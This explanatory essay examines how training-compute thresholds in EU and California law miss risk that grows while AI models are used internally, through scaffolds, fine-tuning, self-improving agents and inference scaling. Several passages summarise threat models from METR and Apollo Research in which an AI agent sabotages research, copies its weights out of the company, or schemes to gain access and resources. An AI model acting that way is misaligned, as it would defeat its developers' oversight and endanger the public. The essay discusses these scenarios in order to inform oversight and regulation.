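# Risk from prolonged internal use of AI models, and what training-scale limits miss

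## Training-scale rules and what happens to a model after training

Companies that build the most capable AI models usually use them inside the company before anyone else can. Engineers run the new model on real tasks, connect it to company systems, keep adjusting it, and increasingly have it help with research for the next model. This internal use, which many sources call internal deployment, can last weeks or months, and some models may never reach the public.

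Laws in the European Union and California identify models of concern by the amount of computation used to train them. The rules apply to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations and mostly do not apply to models below that threshold. A model's training total is nearly final when training ends, but people continue to find new uses for the model afterward, and part of the risk may build up through those uses.

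### From training run to release

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights. In pre-training, the first and most general stage, the developer feeds the model a large, varied body of data and adjusts the weights until the model predicts that data well. Post-training then adjusts them further through fine-tuning on narrower sets of examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Post-training has traditionally needed far less computing than pre-training, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal.

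The unit for all this is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation, and the total spent on training a model is its training compute. For a standard large language model there is a handy approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data comes out at about 10^25 FLOP. A developer can also get there from the hardware side, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reached.

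Running a trained model, called inference, takes about a third as much compute per token as training, because no updates to the weights have to be computed. Once a model has processed about three times as many tokens as it was trained on, its total inference compute equals its training compute. For widely used systems, inference compute can end up several orders of magnitude higher than training compute.

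Engineers build a scaffold around the weights, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. The same weights that could only answer a question can then open files, launch an experiment, read the result and try again. Developers use the model this way for some period before they release it to the public, if they release it at all.

### What the thresholds count

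The EU's AI Act has a special class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong to it once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, though the developer may try to rebut the presumption (European Commission, *Article 51*). That threshold was unchanged in the consolidated version of 27 July 2026, a few days before the rules on such models became enforceable (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. It comes from SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

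California's statute counts the computing used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." by the developer towards the total. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the statute.

The EU AI Act's explanatory text (European Commission, *Recital 111*) counts pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning toward a model's training compute, but only when they are done "prior to deployment". Taken alone, that would stop the count at release. The European Commission (2025) reads it more broadly in its guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models. It treats any further development by the same company, before or after the model reaches the market, as part of the same model, and says a company below the threshold should keep tracking its total compute throughout the model's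 lifecycle. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will enforce the Act on this reading. Another company that fine-tunes the model takes on the provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission acknowledges on its *General FAQ* page that most fine-tuning will never reach that level.

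SB 53 does not list running a model among the operations that count towards its threshold, and a thousand hours of work leaves a model's weights unchanged. EU rules count running a model in one case, when a company uses it to write private training data. Those operations are added to the total of the model trained on the data, including operations spent on discarded samples. If the company generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. The total excludes evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), and exploratory research that improves a model only "through lessons learnt by humans".

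That last phrase is hard to apply to current internal use, because it is unclear whether the exclusion still holds if AI agents run the experiments and draw the lessons. Even on the strictest reading, though, the extra operations would count toward the next model's total, so an agent that spends three months improving its successor's training code would add nothing to its own.

### Why regulators count training operations

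The case for regulating by training compute is mostly practical. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives six reasons: more training compute goes with more capability, nobody can train a model without it, it is an objective quantity, a company can estimate it beforehand, others can verify it afterwards, and a high threshold exempts universities and small firms because large runs cost millions of dollars.

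A regulator who waits for test results learns about a dangerous model only after it exists. Training compute can be estimated earlier, because a company has to reserve its chips before a large run and so knows roughly how big the run will be. The Commission therefore expects companies to estimate training compute before pre-training starts, with a margin of error of up to 30%, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It has to consider how early and how simply a developer can tell that the law applies, and whether outsiders can check. These criteria also favour training compute over almost anything that depends on how people use a model inside a company.

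The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes verifying both declared and undeclared training runs as a challenge. There is also no agreed standard for what "training compute" includes. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, which is less than either the EU or California asks for.

Training compute is also only loosely linked to capability. As compute grows, a model's prediction error falls quite smoothly, but its practical abilities can improve suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored near zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance rose well above chance. Better algorithms also produce more capability from the same compute. By one estimate in the law-journal article, their contribution is equivalent to doubling training compute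 every nine months. The article concludes that a threshold should work as a filter that prompts a closer look.

The EU's drafters acknowledged in Recital 111 that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market or deployers are using it. They also let the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, taking into account its autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can access. That power covers a good deal of what the threshold misses, but it depends on the Commission learning about a change that happened inside a company and deciding to act on it.

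Most of the public argument has been about where to set the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would soon exceed the EU's threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that in the United States, the former White House adviser objected in November 2026 to a proposed threshold of 10^25, about a hundredth of the training compute associated with leading models. He was worried about the cost to small developers. Raising the threshold to 10^27 might well address that concern, but a model would still be classified the same way however long the company had used it internally.

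### What moves while the number stands still

A hypothetical model finishes training at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, above both thresholds. In its first week, a few dozen researchers ask it questions in a chat window. By the third month its training compute is the same, but it has a scaffold with a code editor, a search tool and a memory of earlier work. It spends a day on a problem instead of a minute. Thousands of copies are running instead of a few, and some have permission to change the company's code and start training jobs.

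Suppose the company has also fine-tuned the model on its own research records, using 1% as much compute as the original run. The total rises to 3.03 × 10^26 operations, but this has no regulatory effect because there is no higher threshold to cross. The same 1% increase would carry a model trained with 9.95 × 10^25 operations over California's threshold. Counting fine-tuning compute is therefore of little use except for models just below the threshold.

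These changes can make a model more capable, raise the risk it poses at a given level of capability, or both. Tools, longer run time and fine-tuning mainly let the model do more on a given task. Wider permissions don't make it more skilled, but they increase the damage a mistake or a hostile act could do. Extra copies have some of both effects, because they can attack one problem together and they also multiply exposure, meaning the amount of use in which something could go wrong, counted in tasks, agent-hours or days. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of doing something disastrous on any task is far more likely to cause a disaster over ten million tasks than over ten, even if it has not improved at all.

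Training-scale thresholds were meant only to determine which models are subject to further duties, some of which apply to internal use. For a model above the threshold, how well the rules address growing internal use depends on what those duties require as that use grows. The objection to thresholds is stronger for a model below the line, because its developer can run it indefinitely and with any tools without the threshold ever bringing it under the rules.

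### How the concern arose

In early 2025, the big developers' safety policies concentrated on testing models before public release. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, argued that January that this was the wrong point to focus on. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares this approach to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense because the main danger is to the customer. Merely having a powerful AI model, or using it in-house, can endanger people who aren't customers.

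METR described three ways this could happen. Thieves could steal the weights, which are valuable as soon as they exist, even if the company never releases the model. Employees could misuse the model. The model itself, working as an agent, could pursue goals nobody intended, sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company's computers. Testing just before release is too late to prevent misuse by employees or sabotage by an agent in the preceding months, and it does little to prevent theft. METR asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, secure the weights, monitor internal use and disclose more about it.

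METR's argument was about what could go wrong, and no incident or measurement supported it. It addressed when risk begins, and METR did not claim that a model becomes more dangerous the longer a company uses it.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) introduced time as a factor. The report, published in April by Apollo Research, a group best known for its work on deceptive AI, defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". It notes that such a system may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than a public version, that insiders have privileged access to it, and that the company can apply it to its most valuable work, above all AI research. The report then describes two scenarios. In the first, a company unknowingly gives research work to a scheming model, one that covertly pursues its own goals, and the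 model gains access and resources as the work continues. In the second, AI speeds up a company's research so much that the company accumulates enormous power before anyone outside notices, eventually undermining democratic institutions.

Both scenarios need time to unfold, and Stix and colleagues gave a reason to expect plenty of it. If a model speeds up its owner's research, selling access to it also helps competitors, so companies may keep their best systems internal, possibly for as long as those systems are in use. The proposed remedies included tests for scheming before internal use, a dedicated oversight board, and emergency plans drawn up with governments. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders knew little about what companies were doing, so their report is more useful for deciding what to look for than for judging how likely the scenarios are.

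### Forty-two days of Mythos Preview

Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) draws both dates from Anthropic's own documents. Because the model could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws on its own, Anthropic gave it to a small set of cybersecurity partners and, as of that April, had no plans for a general release.

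So a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell widely was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the official announcement, counting from the first availability Anthropic has confirmed, in February. Outsiders cannot tell from these dates how many employees used the model, with what permissions, or for what. The February model was an early version, so Anthropic may have kept training it before the announcement.

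Companies also use these weeks for safety testing, so a shorter interval would have meant less chance to discover what the model could do before outsiders had it. The case doesn't show that internal periods are getting steadily longer. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch in 2023, while outside testers had only three weeks with GPT-5, though OpenAI may have had that model for longer. Delaney and colleagues were worried about how companies use a model during the interval. As it becomes part of code review, security monitoring and research, its misbehaviour could do harm in more places, and quiet sabotage of the systems that train later models could compound.

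If Mythos Preview was on the scale of other leading models, it had passed both thresholds well before 24 February. After that, the number of copies Anthropic ran that spring, whether ten or ten thousand, would not have changed the model's status under either threshold.

Suppose a developer uses a model internally for some number of days, changing its scaffold, number of copies and permissions during that time, while its training compute stays fixed apart from small additions from fine-tuning. How much does the chance of serious harm rise over that period? How much of the rise comes from the model being able to do more, and how much from greater exposure? What share of the rise would a rule based on training compute alone fail to cover?

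## Gains from tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning

Most of the work a company does on a model after training aims to make it better at something, and very little of that work adds to its training compute. The measured improvements range from nothing to enormous. They tend to be large when the model starts in a crude setup and modest when competent engineers have already worked on it. A leading developer's new model usually falls between these cases, because it has had good post-training by its first day of internal use but its scaffold may have been built for the previous model.

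### How engineers improve a finished model

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts these improvements into five kinds: prompting, tools, scaffolds, choosing among answers, and fine-tuning on better data.

Prompting is the least resource-intensive way to improve a trained model's performance. An engineer puts a few solved examples before the question, or asks the model to reason step by step, without changing its weights. Step-by-step reasoning helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces. A longer answer lets it do more calculation and store intermediate results in the text.

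To use a tool, a model writes a request in an agreed format. Ordinary software then runs the search or calculation and adds the result to the text the model is working from. Models often need a little fine-tuning to do this well. For WebGPT, an early browsing system, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using a web browser. This fine-tuning took about 0.01% of the computing used for pre-training.

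A scaffold strings many such steps together. In one scaffold, LATS, the model proposes several next steps for a programming problem, the scaffold runs the code, the model comments on what failed, and the search returns to the branch that looks most promising. LATS uses about 80 times as much inference compute as a single attempt, and with it GPT-3.5 beat a plainly prompted GPT-4 on HumanEval, a coding test.

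Developers can also sample many answers from a model and keep one, sometimes by majority vote. In an experiment on mathematical word problems, researchers fine-tuned a copy of a model to judge whether a solution was right, had it rate 100 candidates and submitted the top one. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters outscored one with 175 billion that had only one try.

A model can also produce its own training data. In another experiment, a model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter ran the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those that worked. The interpreter matters because it shows which solutions were right, information the model didn't have. In a related test, a small model trained on a larger one's solutions gained about 31 percentage points with that check and 14 without it.

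### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain on a maths test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a coding test, so Davidson and colleagues convert both into training compute. An enhancement's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to give the same improvement without the enhancement.

To find it, a researcher needs a curve of test scores against training compute for a family of models. The researcher measures the score of a model trained with C operations and given the enhancement, then uses the curve to find the training compute, C′, at which a model without the enhancement reaches the same score.

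compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the same idea as a shift of the whole curve to the left, because every level of capability now takes less compute to reach.

A score improvement is easy to convert into an equivalent increase in compute when scores rise by about the same number of points each time compute multiplies by a given factor. In one set of maths results, a model with about 200 times more pre-training compute scored 72% instead of 52%. A better way of training the answer-checking model added 8 points. That is 8/20 of the gain from the 200-fold increase, so it is equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

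Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and builds a scaffold that makes it perform as well on certain tasks as a model trained with ten times as much compute, or 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Regulators still count the scaffolded model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, so it would miss this model even though it would cover the one trained with more compute.

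These gains, expressed as equivalent increases in training compute, apply only to the tasks tested. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic, whereas more training improves it at nearly everything. The measure is meaningless for some abilities, such as web browsing, because no amount of pre-training lets a bare language model open a web page. A very high gain can also be a sign that extra training barely helps on that test. Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of 1.2 million times for one combination of techniques on a maths benchmark, and warned that some of their figures looked implausibly high.

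### The 2023 survey and METR's test of GPT-4

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues examined were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Epoch AI's summary, which shares the paper's title, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reported the main result as a gain equivalent to 5 to 20 times the training compute for under 1% of the cost.

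Those figures are out of date. They describe models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which had not been trained to use tools and had to be prompted to reason step by step, whereas current models are trained to do both. The figures were probably too high even then. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their results from the papers that introduced each technique, and those researchers had good reason to choose tests that favored their own work. The largest PaLM model had also received too little training for its size, which made the gain from scaling look smaller and the gain from the enhancement look larger by comparison. When Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain from step-by-step prompting with newer models, it was smaller.

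In March 2024 METR published an experiment that measured the gains from a developer's own post-training separately from those other people can add afterwards. METR used 195 tasks, from repairing a misconfigured server to answering difficult science questions, and hid them from its engineers while they built their agents. In METR's simplest scaffold, which provided only a command line and Python, the pre-trained GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks and OpenAI's post-trained version from June 2023 completed 30%.

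METR then tried to improve that version's performance by rewriting the prompts, adding tools for browsing and editing files, and having the model generate eight possible actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best of the eight. With these changes, the success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but each figure had a margin of error of about six points either way, so the difference wasn't statistically significant.

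A rough conversion to training compute shows how far this is from the 2023 survey. METR found that OpenAI's post-training helped about as much as switching its best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues, relying on outside estimates, say GPT-4 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. If 25 points correspond to a tenfold increase in compute, METR's extra 8 points correspond to 10^(8/25), or roughly a doubling, though the true gain could be zero.

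METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once somebody has competently fine-tuned it to work as an agent, though METR still expected substantial room for improvement. Its engineers could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, without full access to the weights. A company using its own model internally doesn't have that restriction, so it can continue both the kind of post-training that produced the 25-point gain and the kind of tinkering that produced the 8-point gain.

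### One model in several scaffolds

More recent experiments hold the model fixed and change only the software around it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five current models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was ReAct, a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Another split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. The third had the model write a complete plan before using any tools.

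On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points. The plain loop had a somewhat different set of tools from the other two scaffolds, so the scaffolds' structure may not account for the whole difference. Starace ran every model with extended reasoning switched off, which probably increased how much a scaffold could help.

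Earlier gaps were at least as wide. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. SWE-bench, which most of the experiments below also use, tests whether a model can fix real faults in existing software. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised average success on SWE-bench by almost 40% over the best model in a basic loop. The gap has since narrowed, but the institute couldn't tell whether scaffolds were losing their value, scores were nearing the ceiling, or scaffold builders needed time to catch up with new models.

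METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) is the best evidence against large gains. Anthropic and OpenAI have worked extensively on their coding products, Claude Code and Codex, and tuned them for their own models. METR compared these products with its own generic scaffolds by measuring time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's plain loop scaffold in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, which shows no clear advantage for either. With GPT-5, Codex came out ahead in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

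One reason METR gave for not being surprised by this result is that people mostly check in on the work when they use these products, while the agents in its tests work alone. Even so, the difference in performance between a good scaffold and an elaborate one now seems hard to detect on autonomous software tasks. A poor scaffold can still greatly reduce a model's performance. In METR's 2024 experiment, two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

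### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

Scaffold engineering is a coding task, so a coding agent can do it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two basic tools, and never changed the model's weights. In each round, their program picked an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The program then tested the modified agent and kept it if it could still edit software.

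Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the success rate on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. The agent learned mundane things: to view a few lines instead of a whole file, to replace a specific piece of text, and to make several attempts and have a model choose among them. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent do all the rewriting, progress tapered off quickly, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making further improvements.

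The method has since become faster. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent compare its failures across several tasks, or study how another agent handled a task it had failed. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model. The agent's score on 60 programming exercises from the Polyglot benchmark rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, and the finished agent did about as well on the full set of 225, passing GPT-5's score. This took 40 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. At full speed, those chips would perform about 10^21 operations in that time, which is a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold, and none of it would count towards the model's total anyway because it was all inference.

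On a 60-task subset of SWE-bench, Liu and colleagues raised the scaffold's score from 68.3% to 78.3%, or six more tasks solved. The pattern is the same as before, but the scaffold started with a higher score and had less room to improve. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* lists similar results for other systems, such as a rise from 17% to 53% for an agent called SICA, but the models and task subsets differ too much to rank the methods.

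Researchers then moved the finished scaffolds to models and tests that had played no part in building them.

| Scaffold from | Built on | Moved to | Starting scaffold | Improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
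| Zhang and colleagues | Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Polyglot, Qwen3.6 | SWE-bench Pro, Qwen3.6 | 16.7% | 26.7% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the original scaffold, scoring 19% against 20%. A tester who had used only that scaffold would have seen no progress between the two models and missed 40 points of performance.

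Newer models can also help improve older ones. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini was much more accurate with scaffolds written by stronger models than with scaffolds it wrote itself. An older model still in use inside a company may therefore improve when its successor arrives, even if its weights don't change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes an agent called Live-SWE-Agent that makes itself new tools in the middle of a job. With a system like that, a scaffold could change during ordinary internal use, without a separate project or a decision to upgrade it.

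### More reinforcement learning on the same base

Reinforcement learning counts towards training compute, but it has used little compute relative to the gains it produces. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, with GPT-4o, its likely base. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, o1 did as well as GPT-4o would have with about nine times more pre-training. Epoch AI thought the reasoning models it examined had most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their base models.

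The estimates ranged from no gain to a hundredfold gain across several tests and models, with a central estimate of tenfold. For Anthropic's models, about half the gain came from the training itself and half from the longer thinking that the training made possible. Pairing each reasoning model with its base model is partly guesswork, so the central estimate is reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

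Some of these gains have already made a model more useful than one trained with more compute. OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at useful work such as coding and search, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A training-compute threshold set between the two would have covered only GPT-4.5, the weaker model. Epoch AI expected newer, more capable models to use more training compute again once companies ran out of post-training gains that needed little compute and returned to larger training runs.

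Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models in full, provides the clearest case of a finished model that went on improving. Its Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct scored 12.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after fine-tuning on example answers. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised the score to 35.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 67.8%. Ai2 also resumed reinforcement learning on a related model, Olmo 3 32B Think, after launching it. According to VentureBeat's *Ai2's new Olmo 3.1 extends reinforcement learning training*, this training ran for another 21 days on 224 chips, and the model gained more than 5 points on AIME and more than 20 on a test of following instructions. If each chip ran at an H100's peak speed throughout, the extra training used about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4% of the EU threshold.

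More training doesn't always improve reasoning. AIML-TUDA's *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*, a smaller model in the same family, was trained for roughly one extra pass through the reinforcement-learning data. It got better at following instructions, but its reasoning didn't change.

Researchers disagree about where these gains come from. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, from the newsletter Interconnects, argues that post-training mostly draws out what pre-training put there, much as a Formula 1 team keeps the same chassis and engine all season and finds speed in the aerodynamics. Others reply that post-training can also teach new skills. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes behaviours the model could already reach more likely from training that widens the set of behaviours within reach.

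The usefulness of training-compute thresholds depends partly on whether post-training elicits existing abilities or creates new ones. If it mostly elicits them, pre-training limits what a model might eventually do, and training compute remains a fair guide to that limit, though a poor guide to what the model can do now. If post-training creates new abilities, it raises the limit. The interpreter that checked the programming puzzles suggests how that could happen, since each round of fine-tuning added information from outside the model. An AI company's internal work produces plenty of such information, because experiments either run or fail.

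### Whether the gains add up, carry over and last

Multiplying published gains together is a mistake until new experiments show how they combine. Five enhancements with a gain of 5 each would come to an implausible 3,125. DeepMind's AlphaCode, a 2022 programming system, is one of the few cases with figures for each step. Its builders added six improvements to a model that solved 6.7% of competition problems. The success rates after each step were 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2%. Three of the six steps made the model slightly worse, and the combined gain was about 6. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but had too little data to measure them. Eli and Joel, who extended their analysis for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to estimate how fast gains build up on a given base model and concluded that this would require new experiments.

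The gains can also be very narrow. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use tools including a calculator, a search engine and a translator, had a gain above 20 on factual questions and none on translation. One self-rewriting agent that Liu and colleagues used for comparison improved greatly on Polyglot but fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, the techniques associated with the highest scores built the structure of the task into the scaffold, which doesn't help on a different task. Reasoning training has broader benefits, but Epoch AI still saw essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked.

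A model with a tenfold gain on coding is not equivalent to a model ten times larger, because the gain is narrow. That narrowness is less reassuring for internal use, where the company chooses the tasks. A scaffold that helps only with running machine-learning experiments on one company's computers would look unimpressive on a general benchmark, but it would be very good at the work most likely to produce a stronger model. Six months of such engineering probably does much less for a model's ability to help with, say, a biological weapon.

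Newer models may also learn to do on their own what once required a scaffold, as they did with step-by-step reasoning. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested this by training student models to match, without a scaffold, a teacher model that used one. Students the same size as their teacher performed worse than it did, but the gap narrowed or closed when the student was larger, the reasoning was longer or the scaffold was simpler. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but on the harder questions, the most capable Claude model gained the most from a structured scaffold. METR's comparison and the narrowing that the UK AI Security Institute observed support the prediction, so the trend isn't settled.

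Models would absorb the gains from scaffolds when a company trains its next model. A model already in internal use absorbs nothing unless someone fine-tunes it, and that fine-tuning is itself a gain. Absorption does change the starting point, because if more of a new model's ability is available in a simple loop without an elaborate scaffold, a test on the first day of use will find more of it.

### Why a first-day test goes out of date

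Evaluators use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what their test drew out of a model and what a better effort could have. For this reason, METR has treated its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds. Starace notes that for one set of measurements, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the rest. A developer's own engineers have months to work, access to the weights, and a growing record of where the model fails on real work.

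Suppose a company plans to add safeguards once a model completes half of a set of research tasks. On the first day, it tests a new model in the scaffold it built for the previous one, and the model completes 30%. Over the next six months, engineers rebuild the scaffold, connect more tools and run three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and a newer model rewrites some of the prompts. The model has the same name and nearly the same training compute, but it may now complete 55%. A better scaffold would have revealed part of that rise on the first day, but no first-day test could have revealed the part that depended on techniques and training that didn't exist yet.

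A first-day test can even rank models in the wrong order. The UK AI Security Institute found that the newest models, when run in a basic loop, have historically failed to match the previous generation's best agent. A company that compared its new model in a simple scaffold with the mature system already in use might see little cause for concern.

Davidson and colleagues recommended testing models with the best enhancements available and leaving a safety buffer, so that safeguards start before a model becomes dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, and treated the threshold as met once the model passed half the tasks. It is hard to know how big the buffer should be. A buffer based on METR's 8 points from 2024 would be small, and one based on the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30 points would be large, but a new technique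 on the scale of reasoning training could exceed either.

When METR evaluated GPT-5, it also predicted that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from a model copying itself and operating on its own. It later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found that the prediction had held. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, but the plausible range was 75 to 350 minutes, so wide that a doubling could go undetected.

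## Gains from running a model longer and in more copies

A company can also get more out of a model without changing its weights or scaffold by using more compute each time it runs the model, which is called inference scaling. This adds nothing to the model's training compute, and the company can adjust the amount for each task, spending a few cents on one answer and thousands of dollars on another. Recent models gain a great deal from inference scaling on problems where software can check the answer, but the gains seem to be smaller and to run out sooner on work that depends on judgement.

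### Three ways to spend more on a fixed model

The most direct way to get more from a model is to let it work longer on one attempt, so that it can try another approach when one fails. Very long runs outgrow the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so engineers add software that condenses the earlier text. The steps have to happen in order, so extra chips do little to shorten the wait.

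Making many separate attempts at a problem avoids the wait for one long run. A company can, for example, give the model the same problem a thousand times, each time from scratch, and keep an attempt that worked. The attempts are independent, so a company with enough chips can run all thousand in the time one takes.

Many agents can also work on the same problem. They can search different parts of a database, or one can write code while another tests it, and they share what they find. Together they get more done than a single agent could in the same time, but only if a human or an agent divides the work sensibly and combines the results.

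A single run uses very little compute compared with training. If a model with 100 billion parameters took 10^25 FLOP to train, running it for 50 million tokens takes roughly a millionth as much.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. All k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

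With p = 1% and k = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one success. With 300 attempts it is 95%. A model that fails 99 times in 100 looks useless in a test that allows one try, yet a company that can afford a few hundred tries will probably get its answer. (The same formula applies to rare accidents.)

The formula gives only the chance that at least one attempt is right. With 100 attempts at 1% each, there is on average one right answer among 99 wrong ones, and a company that picks at random has a 1% chance of choosing a right one. To do better, it needs a checker, such as software that runs the code to see if it works. The checker must also be accurate. If it accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, about half of what it accepts will be wrong, even after a million attempts.

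Experiments show the same limit. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which METR quotes in a July 2026 note on measuring ability, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem. The share of problems with at least one right answer kept rising as the number of samples grew by four orders of magnitude. But without an automatic checker, results from common ways of choosing among the answers, such as majority voting, stopped improving after several hundred samples.

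The other assumption is that attempts are independent, which tends not to hold for copies of one model because they share the same gaps. If a model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others, its average success rate is 1% whether it gets one attempt at each problem or 100. DeepMind's AlphaCode fell between this and the ideal case. METR cites figures showing that its accuracy on programming problems rose from near zero with one try to over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. If every try had been independent and had the same chance of success on every problem, a system that reached 15% after 1,000 tries would have been practically certain to succeed after a million. The most likely explanation is that the problems varied enormously in difficulty, so the model solved some quickly and would never have solved others.

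### What bigger token budgets do to test results

Evaluators usually cap how many tokens an agent may use on a task. Until recently the cap hardly mattered. Models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake, so a longer run just cost more. For cyber tasks, this changed with models released around November 2025, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular.

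AISI let the models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when allowed more than 10 million tokens. The average run at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

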